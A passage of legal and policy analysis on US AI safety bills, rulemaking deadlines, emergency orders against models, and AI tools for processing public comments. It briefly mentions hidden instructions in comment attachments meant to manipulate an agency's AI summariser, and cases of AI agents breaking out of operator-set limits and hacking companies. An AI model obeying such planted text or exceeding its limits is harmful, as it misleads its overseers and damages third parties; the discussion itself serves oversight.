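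The 180-day deadline is hard to meet under this procedure. OIRA may take up to 90 days to review a proposal and another 90 to review the final rule, which would leave no time for drafting or reading comments. OIRA can work much faster, but the Under Secretary would also have to set up an office. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the government should start early because it cannot build the expertise for complex regulation in days or even months.

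An Under Secretary who was running late could be tempted to issue interim rules. The bill does not expressly allow them, but the good cause exception in section 553 would still be available. Courts have usually held that a statutory deadline is not good cause by itself. A sentence in the bill permitting interim rules would have settled whether the Under Secretary could issue them.

A late rule would delay some duties but not others. Large developers would have to publish a framework within a year of enactment, whether or not the minimum requirements were ready. But the largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one, and she could not license anyone without the rules. Even if every deadline held, these assessments might not start until 18 months or more after enactment. At the pace METR estimated in November 2026, one doubling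 every 3.6 months, time horizons would double five times in those 18 months, to about 32 times their original length.

The bill is also weak on revising its compute threshold. The Under Secretary would have to review it every two years, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware, and any change would need 180 days' notice. But she could only raise the threshold, even though more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it.

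Bullock makes the best case for giving an agency rulemaking power, in discussing the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan. Under California's statute, a company can satisfy the duty to publish a framework with a few general paragraphs, as Elon Musk's company xAI has done. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency express power to define a good one, and the developers pay the auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. Federal rules could set a minimum quality for both frameworks and audits. Bullock opposed the draft as written because it would have overridden too many state laws.

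### Emergency orders in the bill

The bill handles urgent dangers separately from its rules. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one of several listed causes.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. Once served with the order, the developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to show the evidence and prove that it was adequate. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the Secretary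 could not issue another on the same facts.

A final order would require a written finding with its factual basis. It would lapse after 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Every order would have to describe the conduct that created the risk, the conditions for lifting the order, and any fix that would be enough. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift an order.

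Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The federal trial court in Washington could then strike down an order that was arbitrary or unlawful, and would have to set a schedule within 10 days of the lawsuit. A developer could therefore lose a product for 45 days before any court decided whether the Secretary had the facts right. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

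The letter that shut down Fable 5 was in effect for 18 days, so a judge would not have ruled on a provisional order in that time either. Anthropic would still have been better off under the bill, because on the first day it would have received a description of the danger and a way to end the restriction.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and would let a developer sue if an official used any other method. But officials could instead cite a concern like the one Commerce raised in June, that military-intelligence users abroad would get the models. The developer would then have to prove that the restriction was really based on an imminent catastrophic risk.

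### The revised bill and its two rivals

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare it with two rival bills and report that Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan is still talking to him. The new version sets no binding federal safety standards and no longer overrides stronger state laws.

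That last change removes a timing problem from the July text, which barred states from imposing new duties on developers to report AI incidents. Trahan's office described the clause as aimed at statutes such as those in California, New York and Illinois. The clause had no delayed start, but the federal reporting channel was not due for 180 days. Until it opened, developers might have had no state duty to report most incidents and no federal office to report them to.

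The sponsors of the bipartisan SAFE AI Act published an outline the same day and then a discussion draft. The outline includes incident reporting, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three bills because government evaluators would test models inside the companies, and CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow. They see timing as its biggest problem because most measures would start 18 months later, although the Commerce Secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately.

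The 18-month delay gives agencies roughly the time they need to get from a proposal to a final rule. But rules for some duties don't need that long. Congress could permit an interim rule on incident reporting within two months and leave the safety standards, which depend on disputed technical evidence, to the longer schedule.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, as Targeted News Service reported. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Interim rules matter most for a scheme like this. If the approval duty began before the agency had published its criteria, either developers could not release advanced models, or officials would decide case by case with no published standard, as they did in June. If the duty waited for full notice and comment, the scheme would have no effect in the meantime. Hashim and colleagues do not mention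 interim rules in any of the three bills.

### Using AI to handle comments

If agencies could process public comments faster, they would have less reason to avoid asking for them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of EPA's revised limit on fine particles in the air. The agency took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation. Caputo, a law professor, argues that AI could help agencies work through that many comments and also help judges, Congress and the public check the result.

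A language model can group identical public comments, sort the rest by argument and draft replies. It could be especially useful for interim rules, where comments arrive after the pressure to act has passed and officials have moved on. An agency that could get a sorted summary in an afternoon would find it harder to justify not responding.

Nobody has measured how much time faster comment processing would save overall. If processing comments takes a quarter of the roughly 20 months between a proposal and a final rule, doing it instantly would save only about five months.

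Software that groups and summarises public comments can create a legal risk if it hides a rare but significant one, even if it handles 99% of comments correctly. Suppose 40,000 people write to complain about a compute threshold, and one engineer explains that it will miss a whole class of models. If the software files the engineer's letter under "objections to the threshold" and summarises the group, no official may ever read the explanation. A court could then strike down the rule because the agency failed to answer a significant comment.

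Caputo proposes three safeguards. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system it uses, recording its purpose, tests and versions. If a new version in effect amended the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through a new round of procedure. And judges would defer to agencies that had properly audited their AI tools. The dossier is a sensible addition to the record. Deference based on audits is more doubtful when the tools process comments, because an audit measures average performance, and the engineer who commented has a right to an answer however well the system performs on average. Officials could reduce the risk of missing such comments by reading a random sample from each group and every comment the software finds unusual.

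Commenters will use AI too. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the FCC's 2017 repeal of its net neutrality rules were fake. One college student filed 7.7 million of them under invented names. Many of the fake comments were near-copies, which software can detect, but a language model can write each one differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a much weaker model than today's to write 1,001 comments on a Medicaid proposal in Idaho, which he submitted to a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments received, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them.

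A flood of fake comments does less legal damage than it might seem to, because agencies do not decide by counting the comments for and against a rule. A good argument deserves an answer even if a machine wrote it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) took roughly this view in 2021, when it advised agencies to use software to remove duplicates and to let people ask for the removal of comments that others had filed in their name. Fake comments do harm when they mislead Congress and the press about how popular a policy is, or when their volume hides a substantive comment, such as a letter from an engineer.

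A commenter could also hide instructions in an attachment to make the agency's software rank the comment highly or ignore a rival's. Another risk is that an AI regulator would probably use a regulated company's own model to summarise complaints about that company. The regulator could run models from two competing developers and compare the results.

### One reporting duty, issued three ways

Suppose an existing statute lets an agency set safety rules for AI developers but does not mention incidents. On 4 January 2027, the agency's staff start work on a requirement to report, within 72 hours, any incident in which an AI agent breaks through the limits its operator set. The dates and events in this example are invented.

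If the agency posted the duty as an FAQ on 18 January, large developers would mostly comply, since a report takes little work and they want good relations with the government. The 72-hour figure cannot be derived from the statute, however, so it has the same weakness as the eight-foot fence in *Hoctor*. A trade association would probably sue in Texas, where judges more readily treat guidance as binding. If the case moved as slowly as the hospitals' challenge to the web-tracking bulletin, a ruling would come in about July 2028. To avoid a lawsuit, the agency could write that it "encourages" reports, but a developer with something to hide could then ignore the request.

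An interim rule under good cause takes the agency longer to draft and clear with the White House. The agency publishes the rule on 1 March, effective that day, takes comments until 30 April and sets an expiry date of 1 March 2028. It would have real evidence of good cause, because Google took nearly two months to disclose that its model had hacked three companies, and other victims cannot protect themselves from an attack they have not heard about. The developers would answer that these facts were public in the autumn of 2026, so the agency had time to propose a rule. They would add that New York and Illinois already require reports of the worst incidents within 72 hours.

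The agency would probably lose this case. It can show that late reports are harmful, but it cannot easily show what would go wrong during a 30-day comment period. A court that moved as fast as the D.C. Circuit did in *Mack Trucks* would vacate the rule in mid-July. The agency could still use the comments to issue a final rule, which *Little Sisters* would protect, so the reporting duty might disappear in July and return around the end of the year. A narrower rule that covered only incidents still endangering someone outside the company would have better odds.

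In the last version, Congress passes a short statute on 1 March. It orders the agency to issue an interim rule on incident reporting within 60 days, without regard to section 553, and then to take comments for 60 days. The interim rule lapses unless the agency publishes a final rule within a year. The agency issues the interim rule on 30 April, and comments close on 29 June. Developers could no longer object that the agency took no comments before issuing the rule. They could argue, as the airlines did, that the agency had gone beyond the statute, for instance by covering harmless mistakes in a test. They could also claim that the reporting duty is arbitrary, or that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

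| | FAQ | Interim rule under good cause | Interim rule authorised by statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appears | 18 January 2027 | 1 March 2027 | 30 April 2027 |
| Comments | None | Until 30 April, after it binds | Until 29 June, after it binds |
| Expires | Never, but the agency can edit it any day | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028, unless a final rule replaces it |
| Likely challenge | The agency created a new duty without a rule | No emergency justified skipping comments | The rule goes further than Congress allowed |
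| If the agency loses | It has no duty to enforce | The duty lapses until a final rule is ready | It has to rewrite the part that went too far |

The Paperwork Reduction Act complicates all three. It covers voluntary requests for information as well as compulsory ones, and its regulations treat a reporting duty in any general rule as meeting the act's ten-person threshold, however few developers there are. Without OMB's approval, the agency could not penalise a company for failing to report. OMB can give emergency approval for up to 180 days, but staff would have to start the ordinary approval process at the same time. Congress could instead waive the act in the same sentence that waives section 553.

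Congress could also write the duty itself, as the July FRONTIER Act would have done. The bill would have given a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when the developer knew enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. That deadline is much clearer than the White House's "immediately". But the bill lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident without defining the term, and does not clearly let the Under Secretary define it by rule. She would have had to explain it in guidance, which no court would have to accept.

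If Congress had enacted that bill on 1 March 2027, the reporting channel would have been due by 28 August, 120 days after the interim rule in the example. A developer whose agent broke into another company's computers in May would have had to tell the police within 24 hours if someone's life was at risk. For anything less serious, it might have had nowhere to send a report until August.
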